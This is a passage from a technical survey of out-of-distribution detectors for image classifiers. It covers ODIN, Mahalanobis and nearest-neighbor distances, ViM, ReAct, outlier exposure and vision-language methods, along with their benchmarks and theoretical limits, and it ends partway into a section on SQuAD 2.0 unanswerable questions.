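They often set *T* to 1,000. This makes all the probabilities nearly equal, but a detector needs only the order of the scores, and the temperature can change that order. Here is an invented example with four classes:

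| Input | Logits | Score at *T* = 1 | Score at *T* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| photograph of a dog | dog 10, cat 8, car 0, truck 0 | 0.88 | 0.2514 |
| invalid picture | dog 6, cat 2.5, car 2.5, truck 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.2507 |

At *T* = 1, the dog picture gets the lower score because its logit for "cat" is close to its top logit, and the exponential makes the other two classes almost irrelevant. At a high temperature, the score depends on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 7.3 for the dog picture and 3.5 for the invalid one. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in their networks. A dog looks like a cat but not like a truck, so the lower logits of a valid picture tend to be more spread out than those of an invalid one.

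*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that later studies concluded ODIN succeeds mainly because its temperature moves the score back towards the logits. This led researchers to try the largest logit as a score. However, ODIN's score depends only on the gaps between logits, so logits of 3, 1 and 0 get the same score as logits of 13, 11 and 10 at any temperature.

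ODIN's second step changes every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the top probability:

*x̃* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ log *S*(*x*; *T*))

The detector then computes the score of *x̃*. To a first approximation, the change to the picture raises log *S* by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Liang and colleagues observed larger gradients on valid pictures than on most OOD ones, so the scores of valid pictures rise more.

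ODIN therefore needs access to the network's gradients and some OOD pictures to choose *T* and ε. Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 pictures from each OOD source for this, although they report that the choice of source hardly matters. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, object that a builder often can't know in advance what the OOD inputs will look like.

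ODIN does much worse when the invalid pictures resemble the valid ones. Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as out-of-distribution inputs. At the threshold that keeps 95% of valid pictures, ODIN lowered the false-accept rate only from 84% to 81%, compared with a drop from 73% to 23% on crops from a different collection.

### Distance from the training data

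The feature vector contains more information than the logits, and a detector can check whether it lies near the features of the training pictures. Lee and colleagues measure the Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

*M*(*x*) = max_c −(*h*(*x*) − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h*(*x*) − *μ*_c)

Here *μ*_c is the average feature vector of the training pictures in class *c*. The covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, describes how widely the features spread around these averages. Its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the training features vary little. For example, if the features have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, independent direction, an input 2 units from the class mean has a squared distance of 1 if it lies along the first direction and 16 if it lies along the second.

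The formula is appropriate if the features of each class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that such a model gives exactly the probabilities that a softmax classifier computes. But other distributions can give the same probabilities, so using a softmax classifier doesn't imply that the features are distributed this way. Their better evidence is that assigning each picture to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the softmax.

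In its simplest form, the score detected 55% of house numbers while accepting 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 87% for ODIN. Lee and colleagues raised its detection rate to 96% by changing the pixels slightly, as ODIN does, and combining the distances from several network layers, using weights learned from validation examples. Features from earlier layers often separated in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs better than those from the final layer.

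The distance can fail badly on larger problems. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, tested it on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and got an average AUROC of 0.55, hardly better than guessing. They attribute this to the 1,000 classes, which make the normal distributions hard to estimate. This can't be the whole explanation, because on one collection of scenes the distance had an AUROC of 0.42 with ResNet-50 but 0.86 with MobileNet, a smaller network that also has 1,000 ImageNet classes.

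Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, drop the assumption of normal distributions, which their features failed in a statistical test. They compute the features of every training picture, scale each vector to length 1 and store it. They do the same for a new input and use the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbor among the stored vectors:

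*S*(*x*) = −‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖, where *z* = *h*(*x*)/‖*h*(*x*)‖

Suppose the pictures of a class form two clusters, one at −1 and one at 1 in some direction of feature space. The class mean is 0, so an input at 0 gets the best Mahalanobis score even though no training picture lies near it. Its nearest-neighbor score is about 1, which correctly reflects its distance from the training pictures. With *k* = 1, a single odd or mislabeled training picture near an invalid input would be enough for the detector to accept it. Sun, Ming and colleagues used *k* = 50 for CIFAR-10 and *k* = 200 for CIFAR-100.

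The method has to keep the features of the training set, which for CIFAR-10 means 50,000 vectors of 512 numbers each. It also depends heavily on how the network arranges its features. Without scaling, distances between features in an ordinary classifier did not work well. Contrastive training, which pulls the features of same-class pictures together, lowered the average false-accept rate on the CIFAR-10 tests from 29% to 11%.

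### What the logits leave out

ResNet-50 has 2,048 features but only 1,000 ImageNet logits. At least 1,048 independent directions in its feature space therefore have no effect on the logits, and an input can be very unusual in these directions without any change to its MSP or energy score. Conversely, a score that uses only features ignores which of them matter for each class. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the two kinds of information by inventing an extra class for invalid inputs. The name stands for virtual-logit matching, and the method has three steps:

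1. Find the directions in which the training features mostly lie. After moving the origin so that the constants in the final layer disappear, Wang and colleagues take the *D* main directions of the training features, namely the eigenvectors of *X*ᵀ*X* with the largest eigenvalues, where each row of *X* is the feature vector of a training picture. The part of a new feature vector that lies outside these directions is its residual, *r*(*x*).
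2. Turn the length of the residual into a logit, *f*₀ = α‖*r*(*x*)‖. The constant α is the average top logit of the training pictures divided by their average residual length, so the new logit is on the same scale as the others.
3. Add *f*₀ to the ordinary logits and apply the softmax. The probability of the extra class is the ViM score, and a high score means that the input is probably OOD.

Suppose the average top logit is 10 and the average residual length is 2, so α is 5. An input with logits of 10, 8 and 7 and a residual of length 1.5 has an extra logit of 7.5 and a ViM score of 0.06. An input with the same logits but a residual of length 3 has an extra logit of 15 and a ViM score of 0.99. The MSP and the energy score are the same for both inputs.

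The score is a softmax probability, but it is not the probability that an input is invalid. For example, an input with the average residual and the average top logit has *f*₀ = 10 and scores 0.46 if its other logits are 8 and 7. The detector still needs a threshold based on valid inputs.

Rewriting the score shows how it relates to the energy score. Ranking inputs by ViM is the same as ranking them by

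α‖*r*(*x*)‖ − log(exp(*f*₁) + … + exp(*f*_K)),

which is the scaled residual minus the energy score. The method needs the final layer's weights and the training features, but no retraining and no OOD examples. Someone has to choose *D*, and *In or Out?* (2023) follows Wang and colleagues in using 1,000 for networks with at least 2,048 features.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) calls the residual class-agnostic because it doesn't depend on which class the input resembles. Wang and colleagues think this explains why the residual alone does worse on photographs of plants and animals, where the differences between classes are subtle. The energy term is meant to supply the missing class information, but neither term will reveal an unknown species that has ordinary features and a high logit for a similar known species.

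### Clipping large activations

Sun, Guo and Li looked for the source of high logits on OOD pictures. In a ResNet-50, the average activation on valid pictures was nearly the same for all the units in the second-to-last layer. On OOD pictures it varied much more, and a few units had very large activations. Their method, ReAct, limits every activation to a maximum *c* before the final layer computes the logits:

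*h̄*ᵢ(*x*) = min(*h*ᵢ(*x*), *c*)

Suppose a class has the logit *h*₁ + *h*₂ + 2*h*₃. An invalid input with activations of 0.5, 0.8 and 6 has a logit of 13.3, while a valid input with activations of 0.9, 0.9 and 1.4 has a logit of 4.6. Clipping the activations at *c* = 1 lowers the logits to 3.3 and 3.8, so the valid input now has the higher logit. The detector can then compute any score that uses logits, and Sun, Guo and Li usually choose the energy score.

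They set *c* so that 90% of the activations on valid pictures fall below it. In their ImageNet tests, this cut the average false-accept rate from 58% to 31%, but lowering *c* until only 65% of activations fell below it raised the rate to 75%. Clipping also reduces the classifier's accuracy by about one percentage point. A system can avoid this loss by using the clipped activations only for detection and the original ones to classify the picture.

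ReAct relies on a peculiarity in a network's activations that can change with training. Krumpl and colleagues found that ReAct is among the detectors whose performance drops most when training recipes raise accuracy above the standard network's. Two such recipes are MixUp, which blends two training pictures and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another. They compress the features and narrow the range of the top logits, so valid and OOD inputs overlap more. Scores that use distances or other statistics of the features held up better.

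Averaged across all 21 detectors, AUROC rises with classifier accuracy up to the standard network's 76%. Above that, it declines only slightly as accuracy rises, with a correlation of −0.08. Individual detectors differ widely, so anyone who replaces a classifier with a more accurate one needs to test the detector again.

### Training the network to help

None of the scores so far requires changing the classifier. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, instead train it on example outliers as well as on valid pictures. For a valid picture *x* with label *y* and an outlier *x*′, the loss is the average of

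−log *p*_y(*x*) − (λ/*K*) · (log *p*₁(*x*′) + … + log *p*_K(*x*′))

The first term gets smaller as the classifier gives the right label a higher probability. The second is smallest when every class has the same probability on the outlier. With three classes and logits of 3, 1 and 0, an outlier adds 1.84λ to the loss, and with three equal logits it adds 1.10λ. After training, the MSP should be low on outliers, and the detector can use it as before. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images.

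The benefit of training on outliers depends on which outliers are used. For classifiers of small pictures, Hendrycks and colleagues used a broad collection of photographs from the web, after removing those that also appeared in the valid data. A house-number classifier trained with these photographs became better at detecting emojis. But when they used noisy distortions of pictures as outliers, the network quickly memorized the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. Training on noise also did not help with CIFAR-100 in the experiment by Hein and colleagues. The success with web photographs is less surprising given that a sufficiently broad collection may contain scenes and textures much like those in the tests.

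Ordinary training does not determine the overall level of the energy score *S*, so Liu and colleagues use outliers to set it. They add a penalty of max(0, *a* − *S*(*x*))² for valid pictures and max(0, *S*(*x*′) − *b*)² for outliers, with *a* above *b*. If *a* is 20 and *b* is 8, a valid picture with a score of 17 adds a penalty of 9, and an outlier with a score of 10 adds 4. The penalty is zero once all valid pictures score above 20 and all outliers score below 8.

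A builder who has no outliers to train on can alter the valid pictures instead. *PixMix* (2021) mixes fractals and other intricate patterns into training pictures but keeps the original labels. The aim is to improve accuracy, confidence calibration and anomaly detection together, but these goals can conflict. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks trained on CIFAR-100, one with CutMix and one without. CutMix made handwritten digits easier to detect as OOD, but it made the MSP worse at separating right from wrong answers on valid pictures.

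This seems to contradict the finding by Krumpl and colleagues that CutMix makes detection harder. The choice of score may explain the difference. For the digits, Li, Sha and colleagues used KL matching, which compares an input's probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class. Krumpl and colleagues found that KL matching, unlike ReAct, did not get worse at high accuracy.

### A recent training recipe

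Li, Sha and colleagues also introduce SURE+, for which they claim the best results so far on valid and OOD inputs together. It extends an earlier recipe, SURE, which combines three ideas for making confidence more reliable:

1. The network trains on mixed pictures as well as ordinary ones. For a blend of 70% dog and 30% cat, the target is 70% "dog" and 30% "cat", which discourages extreme confidence on pictures between classes.
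2. The optimizer looks for a solution that doesn't depend on the exact values of the weights. Before each update, it moves the weights slightly in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. A solution whose loss rises sharply nearby is therefore less attractive.
3. The final network uses an average of the weights from several points in training, which smooths out the peculiarities of any one of them.

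None of these ideas requires OOD examples. They change the network but still need a post-hoc detector to produce a score. Li, Sha and colleagues use one score for OOD inputs and another for likely mistakes on valid inputs. Krumpl and colleagues compared detectors and found that mixing pictures helps some and harms others, which is a reason for caution here.

### Comparing a picture with names

A detector built on a vision-language model such as CLIP needs only a list of the known classes' names, with no training pictures of them. CLIP turns both pictures and texts into vectors, and a picture's vector should point in nearly the same direction as that of a fitting description. *In or Out?* describes one such detector, called maximum concept matching. It computes the cosine similarity *s*ₖ between the picture and the name of each known class, applies a softmax to these similarities, and takes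 the largest probability as the score.

This is the MSP with similarities instead of logits, so it has the same weakness. Suppose the known classes are "stop sign", "yield sign" and "speed limit sign". A photograph of a stop sign has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20, and a photograph of a cat has 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. The cat matches every name less well, but the differences between its similarities are the same, so both photographs get the same score, which is 0.79 if the detector divides the similarities by a temperature of 0.05 before the softmax.

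Adding names of unrelated things to the list makes the difference visible. The detector then uses the share of the softmax that goes to the known names:

*S*(*x*) = Σ_known exp(*s*ₖ/*T*) / (Σ_known exp(*s*ₖ/*T*) + Σ_unrelated exp(*s*ⱼ/*T*))

If "cat" is the only added name, and its similarity is 0.30 to the cat image and 0.10 to the stop sign, the cat's score falls to 0.15 and the stop sign's rises to 0.99. The method is a form of outlier exposure that uses words instead of pictures and needs no training.

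A useful list has to cover the kinds of invalid picture that will occur without including names too close to the known classes. If the list contains "traffic light", the detector may reject a valid photograph of a stop sign next to one. CLIP also has to associate each name with the kind of picture the builder intends, which is doubtful for an ambiguous word like "crane" or for a company's internal product codes.

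### Proxies for validity

None of these detectors can check directly whether an input is valid, so each one measures something that usually goes along with validity.

| Score | Expected of valid inputs | Needed besides the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | one class has most of the probability | nothing |
| ODIN | the top logit is far above the average of the others | gradients, OOD pictures for tuning |
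| Energy | the logits are high | nothing |
| Mahalanobis | the features are near a class mean | features, class means, covariance |
| *k*-th nearest neighbor | the features are near several training pictures | features of all training pictures |
| ViM | the features vary in the usual directions | features, final-layer weights |
| ReAct with energy | the logits stay high after clipping | features, typical activations |
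| Outlier exposure with MSP | the network gives them more confident outputs than the outliers | retraining, example outliers |
| Vision-language | the picture matches a known name best | a model such as CLIP, a list of names |

These expectations can be wrong in both directions. If a classifier of cats and dogs computes almost the same features for a picture of a fox as for a dog, those features are close to the training features, give a high logit for "dog" and leave only a small residual, so every post-hoc score in the table will accept the picture. Using several scores helps little if they all fail on the same picture. Li, Sha and colleagues found that adding a post-hoc OOD score to the MSP made classifiers clearly more reliable on far-OOD inputs, but only marginally more reliable on near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data.

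A detector that uses a distance score may reject a pencil sketch that the classifier would have labeled correctly, because the sketch's features are far from those of any training photograph.

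## How are image detectors tested, and what do they catch?

To test a detector, researchers need pictures known to be invalid. According to *OpenOOD* (2022), they commonly treat one dataset as valid and take invalid pictures from other datasets whose classes don't overlap with its classes. They train a classifier on the first dataset's training images. The detector then scores the first dataset's test images and the pictures from the other datasets, and the AUROC measures how well the scores separate the two groups.

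### The standard test sets

OpenOOD is a collection of tests for out-of-distribution detectors, with shared code that makes results from different research groups comparable. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to larger datasets. One of its suites uses CIFAR-100 as the valid data, and another uses ImageNet-1K (the 1,000-class ImageNet).

| Valid pictures | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
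|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Textures, Places365 (scenes) |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard (980 classes from the larger ImageNet-21K), NINCO (64 classes, mostly species) | iNaturalist (plants), Textures, OpenImage-O (mixed photographs) |

In the first version of OpenOOD, near-OOD pictures differed from the valid ones only in their classes, while far-OOD pictures also looked obviously different. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for example, come from the same collection of tiny photographs. Zhang and colleagues found this distinction hard to apply to ImageNet because its 1,000 classes are so diverse. They sorted ImageNet's OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them, so those detectors necessarily did worse on the near-OOD sets. On CIFAR-100, where the sets were grouped by content, near-OOD is not always harder. The MSP had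 an AUROC of 0.80 on the near-OOD sets and 0.78 on the far-OOD sets.

### Results on old and new networks

The newest study, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 post-hoc detectors on eight networks. The next table gives the highest AUROC that any detector reached on each of three of these networks. ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet-1K. EVA02-L was trained first on unlabeled images, then on ImageNet-21K, and finally on ImageNet-1K. DINOv3-7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters, was trained on a huge unlabeled collection, and only its final layer was trained on the ImageNet classes.

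| OOD set | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (far) | 0.938 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.979 |
| Textures (far) | 0.912 | 0.941 | 0.945 |
| NINCO (near) | 0.865 | 0.967 | 0.960 |
| SSB-hard (near) | 0.783 | 0.927 | 0.855 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1K (near) | 0.742 | 0.842 | 0.810 |

Pretraining on more data helps a lot. At the threshold that keeps 95% of valid pictures, the best detector for ResNet-50 let through 59% of NINCO images, and the best one for EVA02-L let through 17%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector for each set after seeing the results, whereas a builder has to choose one in advance.

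The last row is a new test set of 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that don't show any of the 1,000 classes. One is a photograph of a Denison barb, a small fish, which ImageNet labels "electric ray". Every detector let through at least 64% of these pictures on each of the eight networks.

The next table compares individual detectors. The first two columns of numbers are averages that Zhang and colleagues measured on ResNet-50 in 2023, over OpenOOD's ImageNet sets. The other three columns are for Fi-ImageNet-1K, the only set for which Rozumnyi and colleagues give every detector's AUROC.

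| Detector | ResNet-50, near (2023) | ResNet-50, far (2023) | ResNet-50, Fi (2026) | EVA02-L, Fi (2026) | DINOv3-7B, Fi (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| ReAct | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| ViM | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| *k*-th nearest neighbor | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

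The ranking of detectors changes with the network. The Mahalanobis distance was the worst of these six in 2023, is the best on EVA02-L, and is the worst again on DINOv3-7B. A newer version, which scales every feature vector to length 1 and also accounts for an input's distance from the training data as a whole, raises the DINOv3-7B figure to 0.81. ASH, which removes most of a picture's activations and adjusts the rest, led the post-hoc detectors on ImageNet in 2023, with 0.78 on near-OOD and 0.96 on far-OOD, but a variant of it has an AUROC of only 0.52 on Fi-ImageNet-1K with DINOv3-7B.

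The MSP's performance changes least across networks. Its AUROC on Fi-ImageNet-1K is between 0.72 and 0.76 for all eight, although their accuracy on valid pictures ranges from 85% to 92%. It is rarely the best choice but rarely performs very badly.

### Fur seals and black pictures

An average score doesn't show which inputs a detector misses. *In or Out?*, which introduced NINCO, reports results for each of the dataset's 64 classes. The study's best combination, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often take for sea lions. People could easily make that mistake too, but the same detector also accepted 84% of donuts, usually confused with bagels, and 73% of chicken quesadillas, confused with burritos.

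The study also tested detectors on simple artificial pictures, which any good detector should reject. With a network called ConvNeXt, ViM and the Mahalanobis distance accepted every plain black, white and grey picture, while the MSP accepted none. A covered lens or a broken camera can produce such pictures, but testing on OpenOOD's standard sets would not reveal this weakness.

### Known classes among the OOD pictures

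The standard test assumes that no OOD picture shows a known class. To check this, the team behind *In or Out?* looked through 400 random pictures from each of the commonly used OOD sets for ImageNet-1K:

| OOD set | Pictures that show an ImageNet-1K class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
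| iNaturalist | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole class overlaps, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases the overlap is incidental, such as when a picture in the "striped" class of Textures shows a zebra.

These mistakes can penalize a better classifier. One supposedly OOD photograph shows a flying fox with oranges in the background. "Orange" is an ImageNet class, and a vision transformer recognized the oranges with enough confidence for the MSP to accept the picture, which counted as a false accept. The weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so the MSP rejected the picture, which counted as a correct rejection.

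The team's remedy was NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a set of 5,879 pictures. They inspected every picture themselves and removed any in which a known object was even partly visible. They also released cleaned samples of eleven older sets. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that the false-accept rate of EVA02-L's best detectors fell on these cleaned samples, from 21% to 10% for Textures and from 40% to 15% for Species.

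The uncleaned results are odd because EVA02-L's best detectors do better than a seemingly perfect one. Such a detector would reject every truly OOD picture in SSB-hard and score the 41.6% with known classes like any other valid picture. At the threshold that keeps 95% of valid pictures, it would accept about 40% of SSB-hard, and its AUROC would be 0.79. EVA02-L's best detectors accept only 33% and have an AUROC of 0.93, so they must be giving low scores to many pictures that contain known classes. Perhaps they respond to an unfamiliar main subject and ignore a known object in the background, or pick up differences in how the two datasets were collected.

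Fi-ImageNet-1K uses the opposite kind of error, in which an invalid picture is included among the valid ones. An earlier project had relabeled all 50,000 validation pictures and left 2,597 without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues had trained annotators examine these using reverse image search and a language model's description. The annotators confirmed 655 as OOD, found a known class in 962, and could not decide whether the remaining 980 were valid.

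Because the 655 pictures come from ImageNet, a detector can't recognize them by their source. But they are unusually easy to mistake for known classes, since people checking ImageNet's labels had already accepted each one as a known class. The 64% false-accept rate is therefore evidence about lookalikes and provides little evidence about ordinary invalid pictures.

### Outliers that resemble the test

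Researchers can also make a detector look better than it is by fitting it to the test data. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers used test images to choose settings in several earlier papers, including those that introduced ODIN and the Mahalanobis score. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes appeared in both the training and test outliers, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

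In version 1.5, the outliers used to tune or train detectors belong to different classes from the test outliers, but some come from the same source. The tuning pictures for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, which is also a far-OOD test set, and those for CIFAR-100 come from TinyImageNet, which is also a near-OOD test set. For outlier exposure on CIFAR-100, the training outliers are small ImageNet pictures from classes that TinyImageNet doesn't include. Compared with the MSP of an ordinary network, outlier exposure raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.88 on the near-OOD sets, one of which is TinyImageNet, but only from 0.78 to 0.81 on the far-OOD sets.

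Li and colleagues show the same dependence in a small experiment. They trained a network on keyboards, porcupines, and an "OOD" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network assigned bottles and cans to the OOD class, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups.

Lists of names for vision-language detectors have this problem too. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared a list of general words, chosen to be far from the ImageNet classes, with a list of each class's close relatives, written by GPT-5.4. Averaged over eight vision-language models, the general words let through only 1% of iNaturalist's plants, while the close relatives let through 40%. On Fi-ImageNet-1K, the general words let through 75% and the close relatives 59%. A builder who doesn't know which kind of invalid picture to expect can combine the lists, which gave the best average over the other 13 OOD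 sets by a small margin.

### A dog in the fog

The standard test contains few valid pictures with an unusual appearance, such as a blurred or snowy photograph of a dog, so it barely penalizes a detector that rejects anything unusual. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a test they call full-spectrum detection, in which the valid pictures include changes in appearance. Their ImageNet version adds pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise, snow and fog. It also adds drawings and other artistic renditions of known classes, and photographs gathered by repeating ImageNet's collection process.

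Including foggy pictures among the valid ones can greatly lower a detector's AUROC. Suppose only foxes are invalid, and a detector scores every clear dog above every fox and every fox above every foggy dog. Its AUROC is 1 on clear dogs and foxes, but falls to 0.5, the same as guessing, when the valid pictures are half clear dogs and half foggy dogs. Zhang and colleagues report that full-spectrum detection is a significant challenge for all the approaches they tested.

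Some methods that improve detection also make the classifier less accurate on pictures of familiar things whose appearance has changed. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on such pictures by more than 10%. Outlier exposure trains the network to have low confidence on many unfamiliar pictures, and this apparently also affects how it classifies familiar things that look different.

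The full-spectrum test also has a weakness, because it counts rejecting a foggy photo of a dog as an error even if the classifier would have labeled the dog a truck.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues think better test sets won't solve the underlying problem. Detectors check for unusual features or low classifier confidence, and neither shows whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data.

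Detectors that use a network's features can fail even when the network classifies accurately. In one experiment, a network trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 was 95% accurate, but using the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs gave an AUROC of 0.54. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped almost completely.

Li and colleagues then estimated how much of the error no detector could avoid. They trained a linear classifier to separate valid from OOD features in networks trained on ImageNet, using labeled examples of both, which a real detector wouldn't have. Even with the largest network, a DINOv2 model, the classifier's error was above 5% on a difficult near-OOD set. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, since a non-linear detector might separate features that a linear one can't.

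The features that matter for detection also aren't known in advance. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but finding these directions required the OOD pictures. The best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others.

Scores based on the logits fail for a different reason. A classifier can have low confidence on a valid photograph that shows several known objects, because more than one label fits. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the valid pictures, the AUROC fell to about 0.6. Conversely, networks were as confident on striped textures as on valid pictures.

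Measuring how much several trained networks disagree doesn't answer the question either. Training them on a larger set of valid inputs reduces their disagreement but doesn't make OOD inputs any rarer.

Modeling the valid inputs directly and rejecting those with a low probability density *p*(*x*) is not always the best way to detect OOD inputs, even with a perfect model. Whether *x* is more likely to be OOD depends on the ratio *p*(*x* | OOD)/*p*(*x*), which *p*(*x*) alone does not determine. In an example from Li and colleagues, valid inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0, and OOD inputs come from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The ratio is then exp(2*x* − 2), which grows with *x*, so a detector should reject the largest numbers. A detector that rejects low-density inputs would also reject −3, because it is far from 0, although −3 is much more likely to be valid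 than OOD. Ranking by the perfect model's density gives an AUROC of about 0.86, while ranking by *x* gives 0.92.

### Can OOD detection be learned at all?

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies its title question mathematically. The learner is trained only on labelled valid examples and chooses a rule that either assigns an input one of the known labels or rejects it. Detection counts as learnable if the learner's expected error approaches that of the best rule available to it as the number of examples grows. The error must do so at a guaranteed rate for every permitted combination of valid and OOD distributions.

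If every combination is permitted, detection is not learnable, except in trivial cases where the available rules all reject the same inputs. This is because valid and OOD inputs may overlap. Suppose a certain kind of blurry picture is valid nine times out of ten in one setting and OOD nine times out of ten in another, and the valid pictures are the same in both. The best rule accepts these pictures in the first setting and rejects them in the second, but the training examples are identical.

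Even without overlap between valid and invalid inputs, detection is not learnable under some technical assumptions if the available rules have a finite VC dimension (a measure of how many ways they can divide up the inputs) and there is no limit to how many inputs a rule can accept. It is learnable if there are finitely many possible inputs and the set of rules is rich enough, because the learner will eventually have seen every valid input and can reject everything else. Digital pictures of a fixed size are finite in number, but there are far too many for this to help in practice.

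The theorem is about guarantees that hold across a whole family of distributions, so it doesn't rule out a detector that works well on the OOD inputs a particular system receives. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable for some narrower families. The theorem doesn't apply to a learner that gets example outliers, or a list of their names, in addition to valid examples.

### Replies to the objection

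A detector can be useful even if it doesn't directly test whether a picture is out-of-distribution, provided that its results usually match the correct answer. With EVA02-L, ViM accepts 95% of valid pictures and only 1.2% of iNaturalist's plant pictures. Li and colleagues acknowledge that existing detectors sometimes get reasonable results on benchmarks, but their argument shows that such results aren't guaranteed for a new kind of input. This is a good reason to test a detector on the inputs that its users will send.

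The network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks is also an extreme case. A network trained on many more kinds of pictures is more likely to represent the difference between a cat and a dog. According to *In or Out?*, a vision transformer trained to recognize the classes of ImageNet-21K, which include "fur seal", identified the Galápagos fur seal in 92% of its pictures. Li and colleagues agree that larger networks and more data help, but found that results on hard near-OOD pictures improve very slowly.

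Rozumnyi and colleagues provide better evidence that the network often has the information needed to separate valid from OOD pictures. When they gave the vision-language model SigLIP2-g the correct names of the OOD objects in Fi-ImageNet-1K, the false-accept rate fell to 6%, compared with 51% for the best list chosen without access to the answers. This weakens the claim that valid and OOD pictures look alike to the network, but it supports the other half of the objection, because the detector had to be given the names of the OOD objects to reach the lower rate.

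Finally, a builder can tell a vision-language model, which replies in words, to reject pictures that don't fit the task. In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2025) asked such models to sort pictures into the ten CIFAR-10 classes and to return "unknown" for anything else. They report that this instruction was enough for models to reject pictures from outside the classes. In another example, the small model Qwen2.5 3B had to decide whether a heart recording was normal. Given a picture of random lines, it answered "normal", but when allowed to reject pictures that were not heart recordings, it answered "unknown".

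This test uses ten broad classes, such as "cat" and "truck", so it is easier than telling a fur seal from a sea lion. The approach also requires a model that has learned the subject. Wang and Nalisnick found that it failed on specialized tasks such as classifying the shapes of galaxies.

### Inputs chosen to deceive

The OpenOOD suites measure how well detectors catch OOD pictures that arise by accident, because nobody selected the pictures to get past a particular detector. Someone trying to deceive a system can choose inputs deliberately and needs only one that works. If a detector accepts 1% of random OOD pictures, a person who submits 300 of them has a 95% chance of getting at least one through, and learning from each rejection could make this faster. The detector's score usually comes from the same network as the classifier's label, so a change to the picture that misleads one may also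 mislead the other. AUROC averages performance over a fixed set of pictures, so a high value doesn't rule out other inputs that an attacker could find and use. Showing that a detector withstands deliberate deception requires separate tests in which people who know how it works try to defeat it.

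## How is the recognition of unanswerable questions about a text tested?

The easiest way to make an unanswerable question about a text is to pair an existing question with the wrong paragraph, much as the image tests take OOD pictures from another collection. But a paragraph chosen this way often has little to do with the question, which makes the mismatch easy to detect. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, therefore paid people to write harder unanswerable questions. The resulting dataset, SQuAD 2.0, became the standard test.

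### Questions written to look answerable

The earlier version, SQuAD 1.1, consists of Wikipedia paragraphs and questions about them. The answer to each question is a span, a run of consecutive words in the paragraph. Since there is always an answer, a system can pick the span that fits best without checking whether that span is right.

Rajpurkar and colleagues added 53,775 unanswerable questions to the SQuAD question-answering dataset. For each paragraph of an article, crowdworkers wrote up to five questions that could not be answered from that paragraph alone. The questions had to refer to things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, but doesn't name the treaty. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" A system that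 looks for the name of a law or treaty near the right words will answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 100 of the new questions by hand:

| Why the paragraph gives no answer | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't imply one | 24% | who discovered *Y. pestis*, from a sentence about who linked it to the Black Death |
| Different name, number or date | 21% | a projection in the fourth assessment report, when the paragraph gives the third report's |
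| Antonym | 20% | whose extinction made rainforests decline, when the dinosaurs' extinction let them spread |
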